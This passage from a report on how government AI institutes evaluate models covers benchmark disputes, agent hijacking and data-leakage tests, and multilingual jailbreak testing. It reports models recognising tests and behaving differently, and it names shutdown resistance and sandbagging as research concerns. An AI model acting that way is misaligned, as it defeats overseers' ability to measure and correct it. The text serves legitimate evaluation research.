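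Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment also found that the gap between Chinese and American models depends on the tests used. He estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese developers may be training their models to do well on the tests, possibly without meaning to. His analysis came out before GLM-5.2.

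These figures compare new Chinese models with American models from several months earlier, before the large jump in cyber ability that UK AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. They don't predict when Chinese models will match today's best American ones, because open-weight developers may need more or less time to repeat that jump than they took to match the earlier models.

### The main criticisms

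Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored AI models, wrote one of the most detailed attacks on the DeepSeek report, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Some of his objections are stronger than others.

**Private benchmarks.** Hartford objects that nobody outside CAISI can reproduce its private tests. This is a real drawback, but the V4 Pro report shows that public benchmarks can make a model look stronger than CAISI's tests do. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's tests it lagged by eight months. In software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on a well-known public benchmark, close to Opus 4.6's 79, but 44 per cent on PortBench, where Opus 4.6 scored 60.

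CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 Pro look worst. V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 on a public set of hacking challenges, scoring an estimated 32 per cent against 46 per cent, which suggests that the private tests do not explain the whole gap. If CAISI published its old private tests after replacing them, outsiders could check more of this work.

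**Downloaded weights and hosted services.** Using DeepSeek's own app sends data to servers in China, but downloading the model and running it on your own computer does not. Hartford accuses NIST of blurring the two by citing download figures alongside warnings about national security. He is right that the distinction matters for privacy. He also suggests monitoring network traffic while a downloaded model runs, which would show that the weights do not transmit anything by themselves. However, a hijacked agent that can read emails and use the internet can still send passwords to an attacker, wherever its model is running.

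For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but it reached the American models through their developers' services. As a result, only the American models had additional filters in the safeguard tests. The results fairly represent what a company would get if it hosted GLM-5.2 itself without adding protections, but they are a poor basis for comparing how well the developers trained their models to refuse. CAISI warns that tests of the hosted Chinese services might give different results.

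**The choice of American models.** Hartford criticises CAISI for not comparing DeepSeek with other open models such as Meta's Llama. CAISI did include one, gpt-oss, but NIST did not report its results separately in the headline security figures. Hartford also points out that CAISI did not test American models for American political bias. This followed CAISI's instructions in the Action Plan, which covered only Chinese Communist Party narratives, but it means the results cannot show which country's models are less biased overall.

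Most of CAISI's comparisons set open Chinese models against closed American ones, so a difference in results could come from the country of origin or from the open release. Separating the two would require testing open and closed models from both countries, all with the same protections. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, resisted every public hijacking attack, so neither Chinese origin nor open release by itself makes a model easy to hijack. DeepSeek's weakness to hijacking in 2025 probably had more to do with how the company trained its models.

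Releasing a model's weights makes misuse harder to prevent, because anyone who has them can remove the model's refusal training, and the developer can't monitor users or withdraw copies. This applies equally to American open-weight models. CAISI acknowledges that its safeguard results show only how easily an unaltered model can be misused through prompts.

### Measurement and trade policy

Lutnick's statement on the DeepSeek report went well beyond what CAISI had measured. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The tests support an American lead, but V3.1 was close behind on general knowledge. He also said that the weaknesses showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", but CAISI had tested three models from one company. Its results were a good reason not to give an agent built on R1-0528 access to sensitive data, but they could not support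 a conclusion about every foreign model. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking was later evidence against such a conclusion.

Dependence on another country's AI is a reasonable concern, but benchmarks don't measure it, and it applies to American models too. According to Hindustan Times, on 12 June 2026 the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. A foreign company that had built a product on Fable 5 would have lost access however well the model scored. Downloaded weights don't carry that risk, since nobody can withdraw them.

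CAISI also used loaded language. Its first report called Chinese models "adversary AI", as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted. NIST also presented the evaluation as a response to the Action Plan, whose aims included American leadership in AI. By August 2026, the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose a side in the AI competition with China, according to a Reuters report cited in Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Findings that Chinese models are weak or unsafe would help officials argue for siding with the US.

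This is a reason to check the results carefully, but there is little sign that officials dictated them. CAISI published several findings that did not suit the message, including V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Its cyber estimate for GLM-5.2 also agreed with a foreign institute's. When the Kimi K3 assessment appeared, Lutnick again presented it as proof of American leadership in frontier AI. The institutes had described the work as preliminary, and their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark.

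Politics may have influenced what CAISI published more than it influenced the scores. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026) praised CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models and asked that they continue. CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so any ban did not cover all its work on Chinese models. If the centre publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models but keeps the results of similar tests on American models private, readers will get a biased comparison even if all the published scores are correct.

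CAISI's reports stopped including the political tests in 2026, although the Action Plan had specifically called for them. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He called the missing results a critical gap (Khanna, 2026). The plan did not require CAISI to publish every result, so it may have continued the tests privately.

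## What do the institutes of other countries prioritise?

Outside Britain and the United States, governments mostly want their institutes to help companies and the public use AI safely. Only some have also asked them to look for dangerous abilities in new models. Unlike the rest, the EU AI Office enforces a law and may have to defend its test results in court.

Japan's Cabinet Office, in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan for strengthening Japan's own institute, sorted AI safety and security institutes into three types. Britain and the United States build the ability to test models inside government, so that new model capabilities do not surprise officials. The EU and France organise their work around AI law and market rules. Singapore, Canada and South Korea use open-source tools and research communities to produce guidance that companies can apply. The Cabinet Office wanted Japan to combine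 the strengths of all three. These categories are rough, since South Korea also has an AI law and Singapore runs many tests, but they explain much of what each institute chooses to measure.

### Safe adoption: Japan's guides for companies

The Japanese government founded its institute in February 2024 inside a public agency for IT and cybersecurity. Its tasks were to study safety evaluation, help draft methods and standards, and cooperate with institutes abroad. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office counted 31 staff, some of whom also had jobs elsewhere, compared with more than 200 at UK AISI.

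The Japan AI Safety Institute's main statement on evaluation is a guide that it published in September 2024 and revised in March 2025 and July 2026. The guide is for developers and for companies that build AI into their products, and the institute expects their own managers to do most of the testing. Its summary of the current version, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版) 概要* (2026), lists ten "perspectives" for evaluating a system based on a language model. They include harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and robustness (stable behaviour when the input is garbled or hostile). Fairness remains on Japan's list, whereas British ministers told UK AISI not to focus on bias. The list also includes data quality and verifiability, which a tester can't judge from a model's answers alone.

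Each perspective comes with example questions, and the March 2025 revision added many for models that handle images. A company should check whether its model holds back when harmless text and a harmless picture become harmful together, and whether a defence against malicious text still works when the same text appears inside an image. Another example is that a model may recognise a baby's dummy less reliably when there is no baby in the picture, because dummies usually appear in photographs with babies.

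The July 2026 revision covers agents. Staff collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 publications, sorted them by impact and by the part of an agent system they affect, and turned them into questions. From these they added two perspectives under the heading "observation and control". For autonomous behaviour, a company should ask whether it can see and control actions it has defined as high-risk, such as deleting files or gaining extra access rights. For interactions with outside systems, it should ask whether the agent makes harmful requests or sends out confidential data. Staff also added questions to some of the original perspectives. Under explainability, for example, a company should check whether it can see an agent's goal change, or errors emerge, over many steps.

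These lists are useful reminders of what to test, but staff took the risks from the literature rather than from their own tests. The questions also don't specify how much testing is needed, so two companies could both answer that they can stop an agent from deleting files, one after ten trials and the other after ten thousand. A company that has to define its high-risk actions in advance may also fail to anticipate some of them.

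A companion guide covers red teaming. Its March 2025 revision added detailed procedures and reports from a trial on a prototype AI system, so that companies could repeat the steps. But companies still needed expertise and trial and error to turn the guides into test questions and data, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026). In September 2025 the institute released a free evaluation tool with its own datasets, and about ten companies later joined a task force to discuss improvements. The institute has also set up working groups on robotics and healthcare, where companies try out evaluations on real uses. Its director presented a related project to build safety and security benchmarks for Japanese generative AI (Murakami (2026), in *JAI-Trust*).

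The Cabinet Office found that the institute lacked the staff and money to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, and had ended up producing only guides for companies. The institute had released a tool and shared a dataset abroad under its own name, but the electronics company NEC and other contractors had built the tool, and a national research institute had created the dataset. The institute was not analysing models for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's opinions.

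### Japan's turn towards national security

In December 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ministers to aim for an institute of 200 people, on the scale of Britain's. The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets lower targets of 60 staff in the 2026 fiscal year and 100 by 2028. Funding grew faster, with the government setting aside 8.8 billion yen for the institute's expansion in its 2025 supplementary budget, about 23 times the 380 million yen in the previous year's.

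The plans for this money still include a lot of help for industry, such as methods for checking Japanese-language output, tools for checking agents, and research on the safety of robots that work alongside people. They also include preparations for testing frontier models before release. The institute would start with new products from companies that have signed cooperation agreements with it, as Anthropic did in October 2025, and later test agents and robots. The roadmap's subjects for evaluation include chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes, and copyright infringement, which neither UK AISI nor the American centre lists among its risk areas.

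The Cabinet Office also asked ministries to lend the institute 13 officials, though it was still negotiating the number in April. Five would work on data quality, a possible certification scheme, and guidelines for fields such as healthcare and finance. Three would work on AI security and national security. The institute was meant to become more like UK AISI, but more of the borrowed staff would help companies adopt AI than work on security.

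A few months later, a draft revision of Japan's national AI plan gave the security work more weight. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026) calls on the institute to assess models' cyber abilities and to evaluate high-performance AI in order to deter threats to national security. It also calls for a way to feed the results into rules and guidelines, which would give the tests a practical use even without the power to block a release.

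The cabinet adopted the plan on 14 July. Asia Today's *‘해킹하는 AI’ 등장 日 비상…금융·전력·통신 방어 강화* describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in April, as the direct cause of the change. The model probably did cause the urgency, but the move towards security began earlier. In December a committee of the governing party proposed that the institute evaluate frontier models before release and strengthen its cyber testing.

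Getting access to the newest models may be the hardest part. The institute plans to seek it through developers and foreign governments, according to Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력*. Officials would then use the evaluation results to press software suppliers to fix flaws more quickly. The plan depends on others' cooperation, and the doubts in September over Britain's access to new American models suggest that even a close partner can't count on it.

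The institute may also help apply Japan's AI law. The Cabinet Office wants it to give technical support to official investigations into problems such as deepfakes, intellectual property infringement and discrimination in hiring. A test used in an investigation has to show what happened in a particular case, which a general benchmark score usually can't do.

### Language and culture: Singapore, Japan and India

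The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, host Singapore's institute. They do the technical work together, and IMDA also handles policy and foreign partnerships. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes its purpose as driving the country's AI testing and helping to fill gaps in the science of AI safety. The institute prioritises tests of agents and tests involving languages and cultures.

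The language work is meant to find failures that appear only outside English. A model trained mostly in English to refuse dangerous requests may refuse them less reliably in Malay or Thai. Cultural differences are harder to test, because a remark that is harmless in one country may be a serious insult in another. Singapore's institute worked with Japan's on translating local safety benchmarks. Even an accurately translated question may no longer be a good test if, for example, it depends on a local law or religious custom.

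It worked with the Canadian AI Safety Institute to study whether language models grade other models' answers consistently across languages. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 out of 100 requests in both English and Malay. If the grading model catches nine of the harmful answers in English but only six in Malay, the tested model will wrongly appear safer in Malay. Testers who cannot read Malay would have no easy way to notice. Having people grade a sample of answers in each language would reveal the problem, but this requires speakers of every language in the test.

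Singapore also tests finished applications, which can behave differently from their underlying models because companies add their own instructions, data and filters. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's web page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises a red-teaming challenge in which people from 14 countries tried to make generative AI applications leak data, in English and in regional languages. They found that the applications' security was inconsistent and that their protections across languages were inadequate. This is a good way to find weaknesses but not to estimate how common they are in ordinary use, because the participants, unlike most users, are trying to cause failures.

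In Japan, much of the work on language and culture takes place at the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), one of the Japanese institute's five partner research bodies. In October 2026, NICT and two companies announced plans to put its evaluation system into use, according to Mynavi News' *さくらインターネット、PFN、NICTが生成AIの「能動的評価基盤」社会実装へ、変化するリスクを継続評価* (2026). The three organisations argue that fixed sets of prompts go out of date and that developers can train models on them to get high scores.

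NICT is developing a system that generates the prompts automatically. One prototype writes large numbers of risky prompts, then judges whether a model's answers are discriminatory or encourage crime, and gives its reasons. Another checks a model's answers against a large collection of web pages for contradictions that may indicate a false or biased statement. The full system is also meant to find answers that conflict with Japanese law or culture, and to create training data for correcting the faults it finds. Sakura Internet, one of the companies, hopes to have it running in fiscal 2027.

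New prompts make it harder for a developer to train for the test, but they also make scores harder to compare between years. If a model does better in the second year, it may have improved or the prompts may have become easier. Repeating a small, secret set of questions each year would help to show which. The web comparison is weak for another reason, which is that a model can contradict a web page because the page is wrong.

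India has similar aims. In January 2025, its government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute as a central body working with universities and other partners. The government wanted research based on Indian data that would reflect the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity. The announcement described how the institute would be organised but did not list specific measurement problems.

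### Agents in ordinary work: South Korea and Singapore

South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 within a state-funded electronics and telecommunications research institute. The safety institute's best-documented contribution to testing is a joint study with Singapore's institute on whether agents could complete routine work without leaking data. The study used realistic, multi-step tasks in which no attacker was trying to trick the agents.

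Much of the British and American work on agents tests how well they resist hijacking, but agents can also leak data when nobody is attacking them. For example, an agent that prepares a report for one customer may have access to notes about others, and could include them simply because they seem relevant. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) reports that the risk of unintended leaks persisted even in such harmless settings. A company therefore can't assume its data is safe just because nobody hostile can reach the agent, and a filter for malicious instructions would not help because these leaks don't involve any.

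Testers also need to score task completion and confidentiality separately for this kind of work, because an agent can avoid every leak by refusing to open any files, which leaves the job unfinished, and may finish every job by sharing everything it can reach. Employers need to know how often an agent completes the whole task without revealing the confidential parts.

Singapore's priorities seem to have moved towards problems of this kind. An earlier version of its work programme, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Our Works*, gave more space to testing tools, requirements for benchmarks, and technical research on subjects such as machine unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a trained model). The current description adds studies of AI's effects on society, including emotional dependency and people's habit of letting AI think for them. This is only modest evidence that the work itself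 has changed, because the technical research may well be continuing at the university.

### Enforcing the law: the EU AI Office and France

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, and its mandate comes from the EU AI Act of 2024. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission announced a 16-month delay to some of the Act's rules, but the Japanese Cabinet Office notes that this concerned "high-risk" uses of AI.

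The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's order. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks.

Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office run its own evaluations, either to check whether a developer is meeting its obligations when the information the developer has supplied is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access to a model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.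 The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Voluntary institutes have an easier task than the AI Office because they don't have to justify fines with their test results. When UK AISI and US AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they could call their findings preliminary and leave Anthropic to decide what to do about them. If the AI Office relies on a test to justify a fine, the developer's lawyers could argue that the testers used an outdated version of the model, gave it unrealistic tools or graded the answers wrongly. The Office therefore needs complete records of the model version, prompts, tools, computing budget and raw answers, and preferably a second team that can get the same result.

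A company facing a fine over a secret test will want to see the evidence, and the Office may have to replace the questions once the company has seen them. The Office could instead let an independent expert examine the test in confidence, but the company might argue that this is not enough for a fair defence.

A more basic difficulty is that a dangerous ability does not in itself breach the Act. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks, so the Office has to show that a developer failed to do this properly. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills and finds little to worry about. A year later, the Office gives the same model better tools and it breaks into a simulated company network. This shows that the developer underestimated the model, but not that the developer's test fell below the state of the art when it was run. To prove that it did, the Office would need to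 know what a competent tester would have done at the time, and according to UK AISI's own agenda, the field has no agreed methods. Shared protocols therefore matter more to the AI Office than to an institute that only gives advice.

The EU AI Office has to cover a broader set of risks than the American centre. Developers can voluntarily follow the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with these risks and with testing agents. Harmful manipulation may be the hardest to prove in a dispute, because testers have to show that a model changed people's beliefs or behaviour by improper means rather than with good arguments.

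INESIA is France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. The government created it in early 2025 to coordinate existing organisations, including the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory. Its tasks include analysing risks to national security, supporting regulation and evaluating how well AI models perform. The Japanese Cabinet Office grouped it with the EU, but it also has something in common with the British institute, because a national security office attached to the French prime minister helps to steer it. A measurement laboratory is a useful partner for regulators because such laboratories have experience of producing results that others must be able to check.

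### Canada, Australia and China

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is mainly a research programme. The government launched it in November 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The research organisation CIFAR runs projects led by outside academics, while the National Research Council works on the government's own priorities. In July 2025 the Canadian institute joined UK AISI in announcing the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI act in line with human values. The Japanese Cabinet Office estimates the fund at about 3 billion yen. This project makes alignment a clearer priority for Canada than for Japan or Singapore. Canada's joint study with Singapore on grading models is closer to evaluation in the narrow sense.

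Australia announced its institute in November 2025. Its role is to monitor and test new AI systems and to advise ministers and regulators, who mostly apply existing laws to AI. It therefore needs evaluations that show where those laws leave gaps. Australia made an agreement with the UK in May 2026 and has tested AI agents jointly with other members of the International Network.

China introduced its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. The association is a network of universities, laboratories and state research bodies, and it represents Chinese institutions in talks with foreign ones. It is not a single testing agency, so its members' evaluation work is weak evidence of any common official programme.

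| Body | Mandate | Main evaluation problem | Key document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Develop test methods for industry and, increasingly, assess national security risks | Turning safety principles into tests that companies can run | Guide to evaluation perspectives, revised July 2026 |
| Singapore | Lead national AI testing and fill gaps in safety science | Failures outside English, and risks from agents | The institute's description of its work |
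| South Korea | Research and test AI safety | Agents that leak data without an attacker | Joint study with Singapore, January 2026 |
| India | Coordinate safety research suited to India | Reflecting Indian data, languages and cultures | Founding announcement, January 2025 |
| EU AI Office | Enforce the rules on general-purpose models | Results that stand up in a legal dispute | EU AI Act, Article 92 |
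| France (INESIA) | Coordinate state expertise on AI evaluation and security | National security risks, and tests that regulators can use | Founding announcement, early 2025 |
| Canada | Fund and carry out safety research | Alignment, and consistent grading across languages | Launch announcement, November 2024 |
| Australia | Test new AI and advise ministers and regulators | Finding risks that existing laws do not cover | Government announcement, November 2025 |

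## Which evaluation problems have the institutes named together?

The International Network's members have agreed much more on how to run and report tests than on which dangers to test for. They have carried out three joint exercises and published two documents on evaluation practice. Their shared questions resemble CAISI's list of measurement questions more than UK AISI's risk agenda. A wider group of scientists, writing without a government mandate, has been more willing to name threats.

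### The Network and its two names

The Network grew out of the Seoul Statement, which governments made at an AI summit in May 2024. The statement left much of the Network's work undecided. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Washington think tank CSIS urged members to settle their objectives, deliverables and timelines. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested choosing urgent problems that suited the institutes' skills and that they could solve better together, such as setting common standards for safety practices.

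The first meeting took place in San Francisco in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are not members.

Members confirmed the new name when they met in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became the Network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to evolving priorities and the need for measurement to keep pace with AI. The new name dropped "safety", as the British and American institutes had done with their own names earlier that year. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) is more political, stating that CAISI takes part to further technical practices that promote innovation,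 "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

The renaming probably changed the joint work very little, because the institutes had put method ahead of safety findings since their first exercise.

### Three joint exercises

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024, testing Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) acknowledges that two of the three public benchmarks were probably too easy for the model, but the aim was to find out whether the three teams would get the same results.

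When the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model on primary-school maths problems, their scores at first differed by more than five percentage points. After sharing code and reading the model's outputs together, they traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the answers and how much text the model could write. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9 per cent to 96.2, close to the American institute's 96.4 and the British institute's 94.8.

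The American, British and Singaporean institutes deliberately used different prompts when testing a model on reading. The American institute gave the model detailed instructions and told it to reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's. A reader who saw only one of these scores could easily misjudge the model.

The second exercise, in February 2025, had a cyber strand and a multilingual one. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the multilingual strand, which tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to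 15 per cent of the English results.

Literal translation was not enough. For example, English names left in a translated prompt mixed two languages and made the test less effective. Refusals also varied by language. The models avoided direct rejections in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, while in several other languages they sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. A grader that checks only for a direct refusal or a warning could misjudge both kinds of response.

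### The July 2025 exercise on agents

Nine members, not including the United States, took part in the third exercise. Singapore led the work on data leakage and fraud, and the UK led on cyber. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the exercise's main aim as improving test methods, not ranking models.

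*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 leakage and fraud tasks given to two unnamed models in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Some tasks asked the agent directly to do harm, such as finding a fake passport. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page. A third group looked innocent but contained a trap, such as a request to post tweets from a file in which one tweet included a password.

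The larger, closed model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one about 23 per cent. An agent could fail a task by doing harm, but also by refusing an innocent request or, on some tasks, by being unable to use its tools properly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the benign tasks, so the pass rate partly measures competence.

Agent tasks are harder to translate than questions because the agent's software tools must be translated too. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the tool that looks it up, the agent fails for a reason unrelated to safety. Staff checked the translations by hand but could not test every translated function.

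**Automatic graders.** Two other language models graded the agents' work, and people graded it separately. Depending on the language, the better grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the weaker one on 23 to 41 per cent. The graders were usually too lenient. In one case, they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. People also disagreed with each other, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

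The simulated tools did not always behave like real ones. A fake search tool for the code-sharing site GitHub did not accept GitHub's usual search terms, so agents familiar with the real site made mistakes. Some agents also seemed to realise that they were in a simulation. One invented personal details for a false identity, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

In the cyber strand, British, EU and Australian testers ran two open models on two sets of hacking challenges, varying one setting at a time. The choice of challenge set affected the models' success rate most. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, reduced one model's success but not the other's. The second model's settings already excluded unlikely words, which may explain the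 difference.

In the cyber tests, token budgets above about a million brought little extra benefit, even for a model that repeatedly ran out of tokens. That finding may already be outdated, because UK AISI found in 2026 that recent models solved more cyber tasks with larger budgets. Evaluators therefore need to recheck such limits as models change.

The exercise also led to joint work by Singapore and South Korea on data leaks that involve no attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) covers 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee. It divides the risks into five types, including failing to recognise that data is sensitive and failing to consider who will see it.

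*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) found no published Network exercise after this one. Since this exercise, the Network's main shared publications have been guidance.

### The agreed practices and open questions of February 2026

The Network's first joint statement on evaluation came out of the San Diego meeting. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement:

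- decide what an evaluation is for before developing or running it
- explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- match the effort put into elicitation to the purpose of the test
- check quality during design and again when results arrive, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately in the report
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state the uncertainty and make tests resemble real use
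- consider different languages and cultures

Most of these would apply to almost any test. The last is more specific to AI and closer to Singapore's and Japan's priorities than to the main concerns of the British and American institutes.

The members and companies left five questions open. The first is about risk models, which link what a test measures to real harm. The table compares all five with UK AISI's agenda and CAISI's list.

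| Open question | UK agenda of May 2025 | CAISI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Should evaluations use risk models? | Close match: relating test results to real-world risks | Partial match: whether tests before release predict later effects |
| What should evaluators do first when money and time are short? | Partial match: using predictions to choose what to test | No close match |
| What should they share, and what should they withhold? | No close match among its objectives | Partial match: effects of publishing a benchmark |
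| How flexible should report templates be? | No close match | No close match, though it mentions missing details in reports |
| How should they test whole AI systems as well as models? | Partial match: testing agents' safeguards in realistic settings | Close match: measuring AI in real settings |

The question about templates is the clearest example of a question that appears only in the Network's list. It matters more to a network than to a single institute, since results in a common format are easier to compare. But a template that suits a multiple-choice test may have no place to record what an agent did over several hours.

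### What the Seoul meeting added

Members of the Network (NAAIMES) met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It draws heavily on CAISI's draft AI 800-2 and cites British and Singaporean guidance.

Some of the advice addresses problems from the joint exercises. Evaluators should grade every model by the same standard, but may prompt models differently to find each one's best performance. They should compare automatic graders with human judgements on a representative sample. They should also keep full logs, which allowed the three pilot teams to explain why their maths scores differed.

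The institutes' most specific advice is about elicitation. They advise evaluators to try out ideas on two to five questions, refine their prompts on another 70 to 80 per cent of the test, and use the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. Otherwise, evaluators may choose prompts that happen to suit the scored questions and overestimate the model's abilities. Splitting the test this way makes the result less precise, because a 100-question test leaves only 20 to 30 questions for the final score. The institutes call the percentages a rule of thumb, and a very large test would not need so many questions for refining prompts.

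The guidance leaves some research questions open, including whether a version of an evaluation that uses less computing power counts as good practice, and how to measure a model's awareness of being tested when its output contains no mention of it. UK AISI's agenda includes a similar problem in its work on sandbagging.

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that three members also published their own answers to February's questions. For testing whole systems, Singapore recommended using realistic environments, measuring how an agent reaches its result as well as the result, and grading with a mix of rules, language models and people. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding sensitive material such as weapons-related datasets and jailbreak methods. France advised evaluators with few resources to start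 from the decision their results will inform, run inexpensive tests first, and go deeper only if those find something. None of the three addressed risk models or report templates. The Network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities from a conference that Singapore organises for scientists, companies and officials. Contributors write as individuals. They include staff of several of the Network's member institutes and researchers from Chinese universities and companies, which have no representative in the Network. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the conference in 2025, and a similar number from 13 countries in 2026.

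In the first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) divided risk assessment into seven subjects: auditing and benchmarks, effects on society, secure access for outside testers, safety within organisations, measurement science, dangerous abilities and tendencies, and loss of control. In the measurement section, they asked for precise, repeatable results and for evidence that tests measure what they are meant to measure.

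The July 2026 edition, hosted on the Singapore AI Safety Institute's website, reduces the seven subjects to five. Measurement science no longer has its own section, and a broader section on evaluating systems now includes dangerous abilities. That section adds material on how some models recognise tests and behave differently in them. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The section also adds material on estimating a model's worst possible behaviour, for which the contributors suggest testing versions without refusal training, giving models tools, or slightly altering their internal workings.

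The 2026 edition also treats threats as more urgent. Its contributors warn that a major biological attack using AI may be possible "within months or years", and that better tests of dangerous abilities may be critical within months. On loss of control, the first edition proposed estimating how likely particular control methods are to succeed. The 2026 edition recommends measuring specific abilities and behaviours that could lead to a loss of control, such as self-replication and resistance to being shut down. It also has a separate chapter on preparing society for misuse and accidents, which the first edition covered in its chapter on control.

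So the scientists gave more space to particular threats at around the time that the Network put "measurement" in its name.

### Why the Network agrees more easily on method

The members' mandates cover different harms. Japan's guide includes bias, for example, but UK AISI does not focus on it. A shared ranking of threats would require some members to endorse priorities that their governments had rejected or never given them, but all of them can use advice to report uncertainty or check a grader.

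Secrecy is another obstacle, because a detailed plan for testing whether a model can help make biological weapons could also help someone trying to make them. Tegmark and colleagues think some risk research is in every country's interest, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information, but warn that methods for drawing out dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share. The Network's published exercises mostly used public benchmarks, which avoids much of this problem but limits what members can learn together about the most serious risks.

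The Singapore Consensus is some evidence for the explanation based on mandates, since contributors who did not represent their governments agreed on a list of threats. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Consensus set priorities for the whole field of AI safety, whereas the Network was advising on how to run tests.

The Network's focus on method leaves large gaps. Its 2026 guidance excludes red teaming, agent tests, propensity evaluations and human uplift studies, which are central to much of the institutes' own work. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* notes that the guidance also excludes the interpretation of results. Two institutes could therefore follow the guidance exactly, get the same score for a model and still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

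## How do the institutes find out how much a model can do, and how much it helps people?

How dangerous a model is depends on the most it can do and how much of that a person could use. Institutes use elicitation to study the model's limits and uplift studies to measure how much it helps people. Neither method gives a single reliable number, because elicitation scores tend to rise with the effort and computing power that testers use, and most uplift studies have far too few participants to detect a small effect.

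### Why a score is only a lower bound

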